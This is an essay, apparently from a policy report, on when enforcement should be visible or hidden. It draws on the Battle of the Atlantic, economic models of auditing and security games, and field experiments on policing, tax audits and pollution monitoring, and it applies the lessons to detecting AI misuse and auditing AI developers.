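Roskill's *The Battle of the Atlantic*, a chapter in a later volume of the official history, says that the air offensive in the Bay of Biscay collapsed in October 1942. Many U-boats crossed the bay in January 1943, yet aircraft sighted fewer than in any earlier month. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of the Atlantic Volume 3*, German radio messages from November and December 1942, which the Allies decoded, are full of reports from crews who had detected radar.

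In February and March 1943 the Allies introduced radar on a new wavelength, ten centimetres, which the German receivers could not detect. In March an aircraft attacked U-333 without any warning from the boat's receiver, and the crew shot it down. After more surprise attacks at night, Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats and by then the whole German navy, lost faith in the receivers. At the end of April he ordered crews to stay under water at night and surface by day to charge their batteries. Roskill thinks this was perhaps his biggest mistake of the war. Dönitz soon made it worse by telling crews to stay on the surface and fight aircraft with their guns.

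Between May and the first week of August, aircraft over the Bay of Biscay and nearby waters sank 28 U-boats and damaged 22. The share of daytime sightings that ended in a sinking rose from 9 percent to about 20 percent. On 5 August the Germans returned to crossing submerged by day, and their losses fell at once. By the Air Ministry's count, U-boats made 162 crossings between August and October, and aircraft sank only three boats.

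### Making U-boats dive or sinking them

In the Bay of Biscay, patrols sank few U-boats when the crews could detect them and many when they could not, until the Germans changed their methods. Once survivors report a secret method, it is no longer entirely secret. The new radar still gave an advantage for about six months, partly because Dönitz drew the wrong conclusion from the first attacks.

Forcing a U-boat to dive near a convoy was often enough to protect the ships, because the boat could lose its target. Roskill reports that between January and May 1943 only two ships in Atlantic convoys were sunk while an air escort was present. In the Bay of Biscay, Coastal Command needed to sink U-boats, because they were only passing through and diving just made them reach the convoy routes a little later.

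Coastal Command sent aircraft well away from threatened convoys to attack U-boats as they gathered, whereas the Americans preferred to keep aircraft close to them. The Air Ministry found that the distant patrols produced 40 percent more attacks on U-boats and kept the convoys just as safe.

Visible patrols could also leave gaps. The U.S. Naval Institute describes how U-boats looked for convoys in the middle of the Atlantic, where a stretch of 600 to 800 miles lay beyond the range of most patrol aircraft. The patrols had displaced the U-boats, and the Allies needed long-range aircraft and small aircraft carriers to close the gap. Once the Allies could watch almost everywhere, keeping U-boats under water became very effective. An official history from the Government of Canada describes lines of submerged U-boats within 250 miles of the Irish coast in 1944. The U-boats sank three of the 3,360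 merchant ships that crossed those lines, and the Germans lost 29 boats.

An AI company faces a similar choice when it detects misuse. If it refuses a request, it stops that attempt but may warn the customer, who can wait or try another method, as U-boat crews did when their receivers picked up radar. If it says nothing and keeps watching, it may learn enough to shut down a whole network, but it has to prevent the customer from doing harm in the meantime.

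### Why the U-boats withdrew in May 1943

In early 1943 Dönitz could see that Allied escorts were growing stronger but attacked anyway. In February convoy SC 118 had as many as twelve warships, double the normal escort. Twenty U-boats attacked it and sank 13 ships, while the Germans lost three boats. Some of the warships had never trained together. The British concluded that training mattered more than numbers, which meant that a large escort could be weaker than it looked.

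By early March the U-boat command knew about the stronger escorts, and later that month Dönitz predicted further losses to air patrols. But he was still winning that month, when U-boats sank 108 ships, including 21 from convoys HX 229 and SC 122. He lost one boat in the attack on those two convoys.

The exchange of ships for U-boats became much worse for Dönitz in the weeks that followed. At the start of May U-boats sank 12 ships from convoy ONS 5, but Dönitz lost seven boats in the battle. He regrouped the survivors and attacked again. Later in the month convoy SC 130 crossed with 38 ships and lost none, while its escorts and aircraft sank five U-boats. Dönitz had lost 33 boats that month by 22 May, when he decided to withdraw from the North Atlantic. Roskill puts the total for May at 41, and Lloyd and colleagues put it at 42.

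Dönitz said at the time that he wanted to avoid unnecessary losses while his weapons were at a disadvantage. He later described the losses as "a frightful total", a blow he had not expected (Royal Navy, 2021). Both statements suggest that losses were the cause.

But Dönitz had accepted losses before. He seems to have stopped accepting them because his U-boats were sinking too few ships for each boat lost. By the Air Ministry's figures, they sank about 45,000 tons of shipping, or eight ships, per boat lost up to the end of 1942, and 28,000 tons, or about five ships of the same size, from January to April 1943. After the middle of April they sank only 5,000 tons, less than one ship, per boat lost.

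So the withdrawal resulted from both punishment and denial. U-boats suffered heavy losses when they attacked, and strong defences made their attacks unlikely to achieve anything. Visible strength mattered mainly because it eventually produced these results. It might have had an effect sooner if Dönitz had known how badly his boats were doing, but their captains exaggerated the number of ships they sank, which hid the decline from him.

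### The return in the autumn

Dönitz called the withdrawal temporary. He sent U-boats to distant waters with weaker defences, where they sank 100,000 to 200,000 tons a month over the summer, compared with 627,377 tons in March. In September they returned to the North Atlantic with new weapons that he hoped would restore their advantage.

In mid-October, fourteen U-boats waited for two westbound convoys, ONS 20 and ON 206, which had 114 merchant ships between them. The Allies learned from intelligence where the boats were, and chose to fight rather than try to steer the convoys around them. They brought the two convoys together and added seven warships to the eleven already there. Over the next few days the Germans lost six boats and sank one freighter, which had fallen behind.

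Dönitz soon gave up the attempt and moved boats to the route between Gibraltar and Britain. A group of eight attacked a combined convoy of 60 ships there at the end of October, sinking one ship and losing one boat.

The sight of strong escorts was probably not enough by itself to drive the U-boats away in May, because they attacked again in the autumn, when the escorts were no weaker. The memory of May had deterred Dönitz for about four months, until he came to think his weapons had improved. He changed his mind only after another series of losses.

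### Losses that a commander could accept

Hitler ended battleship raids into the Atlantic after losing one ship, Bismarck. Dönitz withdrew his U-boats from the North Atlantic after losing 33 in three weeks, but later sent them back. He had 100 boats at sea in the north and central Atlantic at the end of January 1943, and another 98 sailed in April. Each boat was a small part of his force, whereas each of Lütjens's two battleships was half of Lütjens's force, and Germany could not easily replace it.

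Waters (2023), in *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*, writes that Dönitz knew attacking a convoy was the most hazardous task he could give a U-boat captain. He ordered it anyway because he thought the ships his boats would sink were worth the boats he would lose. In the formula from criminology, the loss of one boat was a small S for Dönitz, so he could accept a high risk.

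Dönitz also gave his orders from headquarters, while Lütjens was aboard one of the ships he was risking. A U-boat captain who saw an escort could dive or turn away for a night, but headquarters could send him back the next day or send someone else. To stop the campaign, the Allies had to deter Dönitz as well as his captains, and Dönitz judged by the results of many attacks.

A state-backed group that misuses AI through hundreds of accounts is more like Dönitz than Lütjens. Closing one account may stop its user for a day, but whoever runs the operation can open another. To deter that person, an AI company would have to close accounts so quickly that the operation gained less from them than it spent replacing them.

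## Theory: when to show enforcement and when to hide it

Dönitz and Lütjens both weighed what an attack might gain against what it might cost. Economists who study law enforcement often use a shorter version of the criminologists' formula. A person breaks the law if

G > p × S

As before, G is the gain, p the probability of capture and S the penalty. The rule leaves out the other costs and assumes that everyone the authorities catch pays the penalty. The product p × S is the expected penalty, the average penalty per offence for someone who offends many times. For example, a 10 percent chance of a $500 fine has an expected penalty of $50.

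The authorities can deter more people by raising p or S. Even if the number of officers and the fine are fixed, the authorities can choose what to tell people about where the officers are.

### Few patrols or many

Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, asks whether a city should announce where its traffic police are. Drivers who know the positions will slow down only there, which is a reason to keep them secret. But if the city has very few officers, drivers who have to guess may decide to speed everywhere.

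Suppose a city has 100 miles of road, each officer can watch one mile, and speeding is worth $20 a mile to a driver. The fine is $100. With ten officers in secret positions, the expected fine is $10 a mile, so drivers speed on all 100 miles. If the city announces the positions, drivers obey the limit on ten miles and speed on the other 90. With 30 officers in secret positions, the expected fine is $30 a mile, so drivers obey the limit everywhere. Announcing the positions would then be a mistake, because drivers would learn which 70 miles were unwatched and speed on them.

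In general, if p is the risk when officers are in secret, random positions, the city should:

- announce the positions if p × S < G < S
- keep them secret if p × S > G

In this example, secrecy becomes the better policy at about 20 officers. A higher fine lowers that number. With a $250 fine, ten hidden officers would be enough. But if the gain is larger than the fine, drivers will speed past an officer they can see, and neither policy works.

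Britain's scarce battleships were like announced patrols, since they protected the convoys they sailed with and left other ships exposed. The California Highway Patrol disclosed only part of its plan for the July 4 weekend of 2004. It announced on television that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80, but did not say where its officers would be.

Lazear applies the same reasoning to exams. Teachers often tell young children which ten words will be in Friday's spelling test, while graduate students may know only the general subject of an exam. Children who find learning hard might not study at all for a vague test, and learning ten words is better than learning none. The published version, *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), concludes more generally that incentives should be concentrated where the desired behavior is difficult or expensive. An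 AI auditor who announces a narrow set of tests similarly gives developers a reason to work on the safeguards being tested and neglect others. That is worth doing only if the auditor has too few resources for a broader, less predictable audit to have any effect.

An authority that wants money may prefer the policy that deters less. Suppose a tax return has 50 items, cheating on each saves $100, and the authority can check ten. The penalty for each false item it finds is $300, including the unpaid tax. If the authority keeps its choice secret, the expected penalty is $60 an item, which is less than the $100 saved, so the taxpayer cheats on all 50 and the authority collects $3,000 from the ten it checks. If it announces the ten items, the taxpayer reports those honestly, and the authority collects only the $1,000 of tax due on them. A regulator that depends on fines for its budget would have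 the same reason to let offences happen.

### Auditing half the taxpayers

An authority can also announce who is more likely to be audited. Lando and Shavell (2002), in *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort*, a Copenhagen Business School working paper, imagine a false tax claim that gains $100 and carries a $1,000 fine. The tax authority has enough staff to audit 6 percent of returns. If it picks them from the whole population, the expected fine is $60 and everybody cheats. If it announces that it will audit 12 percent of people whose names begin with A to M and nobody else, the expected fine for that group is $120 and they all become honest. The others cheat as they did before, so the authority loses nothing.

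The result reverses if the authority doubles its staff. It can then audit 12 percent of all taxpayers without saying whose returns it will pick, which deters everyone. If it audited only people with names from A to M, their risk would rise to 24 percent, more than is needed to deter them, and everyone else would be free to cheat.

| Staff | Audit policy | Expected fine | Taxpayers deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
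| Original | 6% of everyone | $60 | None |
| Original | 12% of an announced half | $120 for that half | Half |
| Doubled | 12% of everyone | $120 | All |
| Doubled | 24% of an announced half | $240 for that half | Half |

Lando and Shavell assume that people stay honest when the expected fine equals the gain, so a 10 percent audit rate is enough. At that rate, the authority's original staff could cover 60 percent of the population instead of half. They find that, in general, an authority with few inspectors should choose the level of risk that deters most per inspector, apply it to as large a group as the inspectors can cover, and leave everyone else alone.

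The advantage disappears if the authority keeps the plan secret. Taxpayers who know that it is concentrating on some people, but not which ones, will treat their own risk as 6 percent, and all of them will cheat. The advantage also disappears if people can easily leave the targeted group. Few people would change their names to avoid an audit, whereas a driver can easily take another road. In the tax example, a person in the audited half would pay up to $100, the value of cheating, to move to the unaudited half. Announced audits of a few AI developers would have the same weakness if a company could avoid them cheaply, for instance by moving a project to a subsidiary abroad.

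Lando and Shavell add that focusing enforcement on some groups makes sense only while inspectors are scarce. If an authority could hire as many inspectors as it wanted at the same cost each, and auditing one group at a 10 percent rate was worth the money, then auditing every similar group at that rate would be too. Skilled AI auditors take time to train, so a regulator is likely to face a shortage at first.

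### Random crackdowns on Belgian roads

Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) reach a similar conclusion in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* and test it on drivers. They define a crackdown as a period of intense enforcement that the police announce to the people it affects, who are no more likely to offend than anyone else.

Their example has 100 citizens, 50 of whom would never commit a crime. The other 50 will commit one unless they are certain that the police will catch them. The police can check 50 people but can't tell the two kinds apart. If they choose at random, everyone has a 50 percent chance of being checked, and there are 50 crimes. Suppose half of each kind have brown eyes, and the police announce that they will check every brown-eyed person and no one else. The brown-eyed citizens all obey the law, and the number of crimes falls to 25.

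Concentrating enforcement in a crackdown doesn't always help. Suppose that raising the risk from zero to 10 percent deters 5 percent of offenders, and that raising it to 20 percent deters another 45 percent. Giving everyone a 10 percent risk then deters only 5 percent of offenders, whereas giving half of them a 20 percent risk and the rest none deters 25 percent of the total. But if the first 10 points of risk deter 45 percent and the next 10 points only 5 percent, spreading enforcement evenly works better. The right policy depends on whether a little enforcement has much effect, which the authorities may not know.

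Police in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders provided a test when they announced radar checks in newspapers, on the radio and on the internet. They gave the section of highway and a period of about six hours, but not the direction of traffic or the exact time, and they usually hid the radar. The researchers estimated that drivers on the two main highways had a 20 to 24 percent chance of passing a working radar during an announced period and a 1 to 2 percent chance otherwise. The data cover 6.5 million vehicles and 206,146 tickets from 2000 to 2003.

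Announcements reduced the share of drivers who were speeding by 2 to 19 percent, depending on the road and the statistical model. Controlling for traffic, holidays and the time of year lowers the top of that range to about 16 percent. With these controls, the effect on the smallest of the three highways was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Only 3 to 5 percent of drivers were speeding without an announcement, so the absolute reduction with these controls was less than half a percentage point.

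This is a modest response to a risk that rose more than tenfold. Some drivers probably never heard the announcements. The researchers also calculated the risk from police records rather than by asking drivers, so the risk drivers perceived may have risen less. Still, the police scheduled the checks at least a month ahead in a fairly mechanical rotation, so they are unlikely to have simply chosen times when people would have driven more slowly anyway.

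Some criminologists see a crackdown as a bluff that makes people overestimate the risk afterwards, as the scarecrow patrols did with U-boat captains. Speeding didn't fall on other roads while an announced check was under way, as it should have if announcements worked mainly by reminding drivers about the police. Drivers had little reason to avoid the announced roads, because the alternatives were slow country roads with traffic lights, and obeying the limit added only about three minutes to a speeding driver's trip over 40 kilometres. An AI user who wants to avoid a monitored service may have a much better alternative.

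The police had the budget for only a limited number of tickets. When that number grew from 33,951 in 2000 to 78,136 in 2002, they announced about five times as many checks and kept the risk during each one about the same. Eeckhout and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that once a crackdown is intense enough, extra resources should go into covering more people. The police also did some unannounced checks. In Lazear's simplest model, drivers outside the announced area face no risk, but Eeckhout and colleagues show that keeping a small risk there generally works better.

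An authority can also give warnings that are informative but not completely reliable. In *How Bayesian Persuasion Can Help Reduce Illegal Parking*, Hernández and Neeman (2022) study how to combine the placement of enforcement with messages about it. "Bayesian persuasion" means choosing in advance a rule for what to tell people, knowing they will revise their beliefs sensibly in response to what they hear.

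Suppose wardens patrol a street on 30 percent of days, and drivers will park illegally unless the chance of a patrol is at least 50 percent. If the city says nothing, they park illegally every day. If it truthfully announces each day whether there is a patrol, it deters them on 30 percent of days. If it instead issues a warning on every patrol day and on an equal number of days without a patrol, a warning means a 50 percent chance of a patrol, and the city deters drivers on 60 percent of days. This method depends on drivers trusting the city to follow its rule. If the city gives a few more false warnings than they expect, and they notice, the warnings will stop working even on days when the wardens are there.

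### Random schedules that an attacker can study

Speeding drivers mostly react to the police, but a terrorist or a professional criminal may watch for weeks before choosing a target. Researchers model this as a security game, in which the defender commits to a policy and the attacker studies it before picking the best target. This is a Stackelberg game, meaning that one side commits first and the other responds.

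In a simple example, a defender has one guard and two targets, A and B. The table gives the value of each outcome, first to the defender and then to the attacker.

| Attack on | If guarded | If unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, −1 | −3, 3 |
| B | 3, −2 | −3, 4 |

If the guard is always at A, the attacker goes to B and the defender gets −3. Always guarding B fails in the same way, because the attacker goes to A. The defender does better by tossing a coin each day to decide where to send the guard. An attack on either target is then worth 1 to the attacker on average:

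- Attack on A: 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 3 = 1
- Attack on B: 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 4 = 1

The defender gets an average of 0 if the attacker picks B and −0.5 if the attacker picks A. Researchers usually assume that an indifferent attacker picks the target that is better for the defender, which here is B. The defender can get nearly the same result without this assumption by guarding A on 51 percent of days. This makes B slightly more attractive to the attacker, and the defender's average falls only to −0.06.

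A defender who assigns protection at random can make the policy public without weakening the defence, as long as each day's assignment stays secret. For AI oversight, this would mean publishing how often auditors visit and how they choose what to examine, but not the date or subject of the next visit.

The coin toss protects the targets better, but it doesn't deter the attacker, who still expects to gain 1 from an attack. If not attacking is worth 0, the defender would have to guard A at least 75 percent of the time and B at least 67 percent of the time to make attacking pointless. That takes nearly one and a half guards. Clever scheduling can reduce the harm an attacker does, but it can only partly make up for a shortage of guards.

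### Los Angeles airport and the port of Boston

In August 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to set random times and places for vehicle checkpoints, and a few months later they extended it to dog patrols. The program gives more weight to places where an attack would do more harm, and it allows for several types of attacker. Officers can override its schedule, but it warns them if their changes make the pattern too predictable.

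In *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, Pita, Jain and colleagues compared ARMOR's schedules with ones that gave every location an equal chance of being covered. In their simulations, three dog teams on an ARMOR schedule did better than six on an equal-chance schedule. With two checkpoints, one of the two types of simulated attacker stayed away. But the simulations used the same estimates of gains and losses that ARMOR uses to choose its schedules, so they could not show whether those estimates were right.

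The evidence from the airport itself is weaker. The police had alternated checkpoints, so one open today would be closed tomorrow, and ARMOR ended that pattern. One checkpoint accounted for under 5 percent of use in one week and about 24 percent in another. The police liked the system and were glad to stop writing schedules by hand. They also arrested several people at its checkpoints, mostly for trying to bring weapons into the airport. Pita and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment and that the schedule may not have been responsible for the arrests.

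The United States Coast Guard has used a related program, PROTECT, to schedule boat patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011. An, Ordóñez and colleagues (2013), in *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard*, describe how they dropped the assumption that attackers always choose the best target. In their model, the probability of an attack on target i is proportional to

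e^(λ × Uᵢ)

where Uᵢ is the value of attacking that target and λ measures how carefully the attacker chooses. If λ is zero, the attacker picks at random, and if it is very large, the attacker almost always picks the best target. In the game with two targets, this attacker would respond to the coin toss by choosing A half the time, and the defender's average would be −0.25 instead of 0.

The Coast Guard compared patrols before and after it introduced the program. Human schedulers had sent out few boats on one day of the week and many on another, and the boats had not always visited the most important places most often. Both patterns disappeared. A team the Coast Guard had set up to think like terrorists judged that the patrols had become a better deterrent. Crews began reporting illegal activity in the port, and businesses there remarked that the Coast Guard seemed to be everywhere, although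 it was using no more boats than before.

These results are encouraging, but the crews had also received better guidance on how to patrol, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the schedule. The mock attackers gave an expert opinion about deterrence, and no one could count the real attackers who stayed away. The evaluations at both sites show that random schedules were harder to predict, but not how many attacks they prevented.

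### When offenders have somewhere else to go

Security games include displacement because the attacker always looks for the weakest target. Nagin and colleagues leave it out of their model of criminal opportunities. They assume that offenders attack every target whose risk of capture is no higher than the most they will accept. When police raise the risk at one target above that limit, they prevent a crime without displacing it, because offenders were already going to attack all the other targets within the limit.

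In their worked example, police secure the targets with a risk between 30 and 40 percent. Out of every 1,000 targets, this cuts the number easy enough for offenders from 64 to 27, so there are 37 fewer crimes if offenders have time for every easy target. If they have time for only 20 crimes, crime does not fall at all, because enough easy targets remain. If they have time for 40, crime falls from 40 to 27.

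Displacement cancels deterrence completely when the remaining easy targets are enough for all the crimes offenders want to commit, and offenders can reach them with little trouble. Lütjens could give up two convoys because he could find plenty of unescorted ships. Open-weight models are an extreme case, because any number of people can use copies of the same model. If one is good enough for a particular misuse, the supply of unmonitored alternatives will never run out, and monitoring commercial services will only inconvenience people who know they are monitored. If none is good enough, those people have to accept the risk of detection or give up.

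Enforcement can also be too weak to deter offenders. Raising the risk of being caught at a target from 20 to 30 percent won't deter those who will accept 40 percent, although it produces more arrests. Nagin and colleagues warn that this can happen when officers visit a high-crime street too briefly or at predictable times.

Offenders also differ in how much risk they will take. If all of them accept a risk of up to 25 percent, they attack about 16 of the 1,000 targets in this model. If their limits range from zero to 50 percent with the same average, they attack about 22, because bold offenders add more targets than timid ones give up. Monitoring that discourages the average misuser of an AI model could therefore fail to prevent much of the harm, especially if the boldest misusers are also the most capable.

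### What the actor has to know, weigh and lose

All these models depend on the actor knowing the odds of being checked. Taxpayers have to hear about the 12 percent audit rate, and a terrorist has to watch the patrols long enough to learn how often they visit each target. Companies facing a new AI law would have no record of past inspections to learn from. If they guessed that the risk was 2 percent when it was 12, the regulator would catch many of them before inspections began to have a deterrent effect.

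The actor also has to weigh the odds roughly as the rule describes. Lando and Shavell's taxpayers care only about the average outcome, so they will accept a 6 percent chance of losing $1,000 to gain $100. A cautious person might refuse, and a desperate one might still cheat at 12 percent. In a company, a manager who skips a safety test to meet a deadline may get a bonus while the shareholders pay any fine, so the manager can gain from the violation even if the company loses.

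Finally, the authorities have to be able to impose the penalty. A tax cheat with only $500 to lose faces an expected fine of $60 at a 12 percent audit rate, not $120, and will cheat. Hackers whose own government protects them may have almost nothing to lose, and the defender may not be sure who they are. No court can collect a fine from states that inspect each other's weapons.

Denial can still work on such actors, because a failed attack on a guarded target could waste their effort and resources even if no one is arrested.

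## Experiments with police, tax audits and pollution monitors

Models of enforcement predict what a well-informed offender would do. To see what people actually do, researchers must compare places or people with different amounts of enforcement. Simple comparisons mislead because cities send more police where crime is high. *Using Terror Alert Levels to Estimate the Effect of Police on Crime* (Klick and Tabarrok, 2005) cites a survey in which most studies found either no link between police numbers and crime or more crime where there were more police. In better studies, researchers assign enforcement at random or use an event that changed police presence for reasons unrelated to ordinary crime.

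### Police that offenders could see

In 1972 the police of Kansas City, Missouri, began a year-long experiment on 15 patrol beats. In five beats, cars stopped patrolling and came only when called. Another five kept the usual single car, and the remaining five had two or three times as many. *The Kansas City Preventive Patrol Experiment* (Kelling, Pate and colleagues, 1974) found no significant difference in crime or in residents' fear of it. With only five beats in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and police cars still drove through the unpatrolled beats to answer calls. Residents mostly did not notice the change, and offenders may not have either.

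The police in Minneapolis later concentrated patrols in much smaller places. They picked 110 "hot spots", clusters of addresses that produced many calls about crime, and roughly doubled police presence in a randomly chosen half of them. Sherman and Weisburd (1995), in *General Deterrent Effects of Police Patrol in Crime "Hot Spots"*, report that calls about crime were 6 to 13 percent lower there than in the other half, and that observers saw disorder about half as often. The trial did not measure whether offenders moved elsewhere.

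A better test of displacement came from Buenos Aires, where the government posted police guards outside Jewish and Muslim institutions after terrorists bombed the city's main Jewish centre in July 1994. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004), in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, found that car theft fell by 75 percent on the guarded blocks, with little or no change one or two blocks away. The guards protected only the cars near them, much as a battleship protected only its own convoy. The thieves don't seem to have moved to nearby blocks, but if they spread out across the rest of the city, the increase on any one block would have been too small to detect.

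Klick and Tabarrok studied a similar shift of police in Washington. When the federal government raised its terror alert from "elevated" to "high", the city's police sent out more patrols and switched on cameras around the National Mall. The alert was high four times during the 506-day study, for 65 days in all. Because the alerts began and ended repeatedly, an unrelated trend in crime is unlikely to explain the results.

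On high-alert days, the police district containing the Mall and the White House had 2.6 fewer crimes than usual, a fall of about 15 percent from a daily average of 17. Thefts of cars and from cars fell by 43 percent there and burglaries by 15 percent, but violent crime did not change. Crime in the city's other six districts fell slightly, by an amount too small to distinguish from zero, which suggests that offenders did not move there. A lack of tourists can't explain much of the drop, since midday metro ridership fell by less than 3 percent and burglars do not depend on tourists.

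It is less clear how much extra policing produced the effect. The police would not confirm their staffing, but Klick and Tabarrok heard unofficially that officers switched from three eight-hour shifts a day to two twelve-hour shifts, which would put 50 percent more of them on the street at any time. If that figure is right, 10 percent more police meant about 3 percent less crime. The cameras came on at the same time, so they may have caused some of the drop.

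A much larger experiment in Bogotá had less encouraging results. In 2016 the city randomly assigned 1,919 high-crime streets to receive double the usual police patrols, better lighting and cleaning, both, or neither. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) found at most a modest fall in crime on the treated streets, and signs that property crime had moved to streets nearby. Homicide and rape may have fallen across the city. The paper suggests that a strong state presence might deter crimes of passion more easily than calculated ones, although violent crime in Washington showed no such response. If this is right, oversight may be less effective at deterring AI misuse, because a company has time to weigh the risks before deciding whether to evade an audit.

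Deterrence can also last after the police have left. *The Effect of Police Patrol on Car Accidents* (Sarit Weisburd, 2013) tracked 873 Dallas police cars through 2009. To exclude cars that commanders had sent to dangerous roads, it counted only those that were in an area because they were on the way to or from a call. A parked or very slow police car cut accidents around it by at least 9 percent. If an area had unusually many such cars on two days, its accident rate at the same time of day was almost 40 percent lower over the next week. Regular commuters apparently came to expect police there and drove more carefully even when there were none.

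Moving police cars had no such immediate benefit, and in heavy traffic they may have caused accidents. The large percentage reductions are also small in absolute terms because accidents are rare. In an average area, the chance of an accident in a given 15-minute period was 0.13 percent, so a 40 percent reduction lowers it by only 0.05 percentage points.

### Checkpoints that stay put

Drivers who learn where the police usually are can also work out which places are unwatched. Weisburd reviews earlier traffic studies that reached different conclusions about how long the effects of policing last. At urban junctions in the United States, violations returned to normal as soon as the officer left. In another study, nine hours a day of police activity slowed drivers by 0.9 to 4.8 kilometres an hour, and the effect lasted for two to eight weeks after the activity ended.

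Two programmes spread extra enforcement across a wide area for a year or more, with different results. In Queensland, Australia, the police sent officers to random places at random times, and the annual number of accidents fell by 12 percent. In Israel, the police stepped up enforcement on 700 kilometres of road and saw little improvement. The Israeli evaluators concluded that shorter and more concentrated efforts would work better. Comparing the Minneapolis police experiment with the earlier one in Kansas City leads to the same conclusion.

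In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019) compared fixed and rotating police checkpoints for catching drunk drivers at night in the Indian state of Rajasthan. They randomly assigned some police stations to keep the checkpoint at the best single location and others to rotate it among three. The rotating checkpoints reduced accidents at night by 17 percent and deaths by 25 percent. The fixed ones had no significant effect, because drivers learned where they were and took other roads.

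The Rajasthan result seems to contradict Lazear's finding that a city with very few officers should announce where they are. But drivers in his model can avoid a fine only by not speeding, whereas drunk drivers in Rajasthan could take another road. The announced speed checks in Belgium worked partly because the only other routes were slow country roads.

### Car trackers that thieves could not see

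Lojack is a radio transmitter that an owner hides in a car. If somebody steals the car, police can follow the signal, sometimes to a workshop full of other stolen cars. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998), Ayres and Levitt found that car theft fell sharply in large American cities once Lojack became available, while rates of other crimes barely changed. The owners who bought Lojack received less than a tenth of the benefit. The rest went to people without it, because thieves can't tell from the outside which cars have a transmitter, so stealing any car is risky.

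Ford's customers in Mexico had better protection than the American buyers. Ford fitted Lojack to all new cars of certain models in some states, so thieves could identify these cars by their model. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) reports that the risk of theft for those models fell by 48 percent, but some of the thefts moved to other car owners in states where the system did not operate.

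The first condition for deterrence, that the actor sees the oversight, therefore needs qualifying. Thieves have to know that trackers exist and are common enough to worry about, but trackers protect the most cars when thieves can't tell which cars have them. An AI company could similarly publicise that it monitors its customers without revealing which behaviour triggers a closer look.

### Road projects and polluting factories

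Experiments on organisations are rarer than experiments on individuals. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Olken worked with 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. The normal chance of a government audit was about 4 percent, but officials in some randomly chosen villages learned before construction began that an audit was certain. After the roads were built, engineers dug into each one to see what was in it, estimated what it should have cost, and compared this with what the village claimed to have spent.

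Making an audit certain reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. Encouraging villagers to attend meetings and hold officials to account had little effect on average. The audit warning also changed the form of the corruption, as officials in the villages facing an audit gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives. A good deal of money still disappeared even though an audit was certain. The officials apparently believed that an auditor would miss some of it or that the punishment would be bearable.

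In much of the United States, air quality monitors have measured fine particles only every sixth day, on a schedule the government publishes in advance. Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) used satellite measurements to show that the air near these monitors was about 1.6 percent dirtier on days when they were off. The gap was wider when a city was at risk of breaking the federal limit, and cities issued more pollution warnings to residents on monitored days, so local governments may have helped to lower pollution on those days.

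The average gap is small, and many sources of pollution, such as homes and traffic, can't easily follow a six-day cycle. But nature has no six-day cycle, so the pattern is strong evidence that somebody was responding to the monitoring schedule. Those who responded moved some of their pollution to days when nobody was measuring it. An AI developer that knew when auditors would examine its safeguards could similarly relax them on other days.

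Who pays the auditor also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly placed some factories under a new system. A central fund paid the auditors, the researchers assigned them to factories, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors' reports became more accurate, and the factories, which had been audited all along, reduced their pollution only once they could no longer expect a favourable report.

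### Minnesota warns its taxpayers

In January 1995, Minnesota's tax commissioner wrote to tell 1,724 randomly selected taxpayers that the state would examine the 1994 state and federal returns they were about to file, and that it might reopen earlier years if it found irregularities. The state then compared the change in their reported income and tax from the previous year with the change for about 3,400 similar people who had received no letter.

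The state's own report, *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman 1996), divides taxpayers by income and by risk of evasion. Those in the high-risk group had business or farm income and paid estimated tax quarterly, so they had income from which no employer withheld tax. The table shows how much more or less, on average, people who received the letter reported than people who did not.

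| Taxpayers | Reported income | State tax |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $100,000 a year, low risk | +$670 | +$36 |
| Up to $100,000 a year, high risk | +$2,004 | +$186 |
| Up to $100,000 a year, all | +$1,131 | +$87 |
| Over $100,000 a year | −$1,945 | −$288 |

Taxpayers with low and middle incomes paid about 6 percent more tax after the warning, and those at high risk paid almost 10 percent more. The experiment deliberately oversampled high-risk people. After correcting for this, Coleman estimates an average gain of $41 per taxpayer rather than $87.

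The extra tax came mainly from people who could hide income. Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian (2001), in *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, found no statistically significant effect on taxpayers without self-employment income, farm income or estimated tax payments. The letter raised tax by an average of $736 in one small group with business or farm income and large deductions. That figure is probably too high, because a computer search picked out the group for its strong response, but it supports the idea that a small minority does much of the evading.

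Past corrections seem to have made the threat more convincing. Taxpayers whose previous returns the department had corrected responded to the letter by reporting more income and paying more tax. The state also sent 600 people a plain letter listing telephone numbers for help, to check whether any letter from the tax office would have the same effect. The state found no effect from the plain letter, but 600 people were too few to settle the question.

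### The taxpayers who reported less

Taxpayers with incomes over $100,000 responded differently. Their average fall of $288 in the table is very weak evidence by itself, because the margin of error is far larger. Rich people's incomes can change enormously from year to year, so a few extreme cases dominate the average. A test that ranks the changes, and so gives less weight to extreme ones, found that the warning had lowered reported tax. A result that strong would occur by chance less than once in a hundred such experiments.

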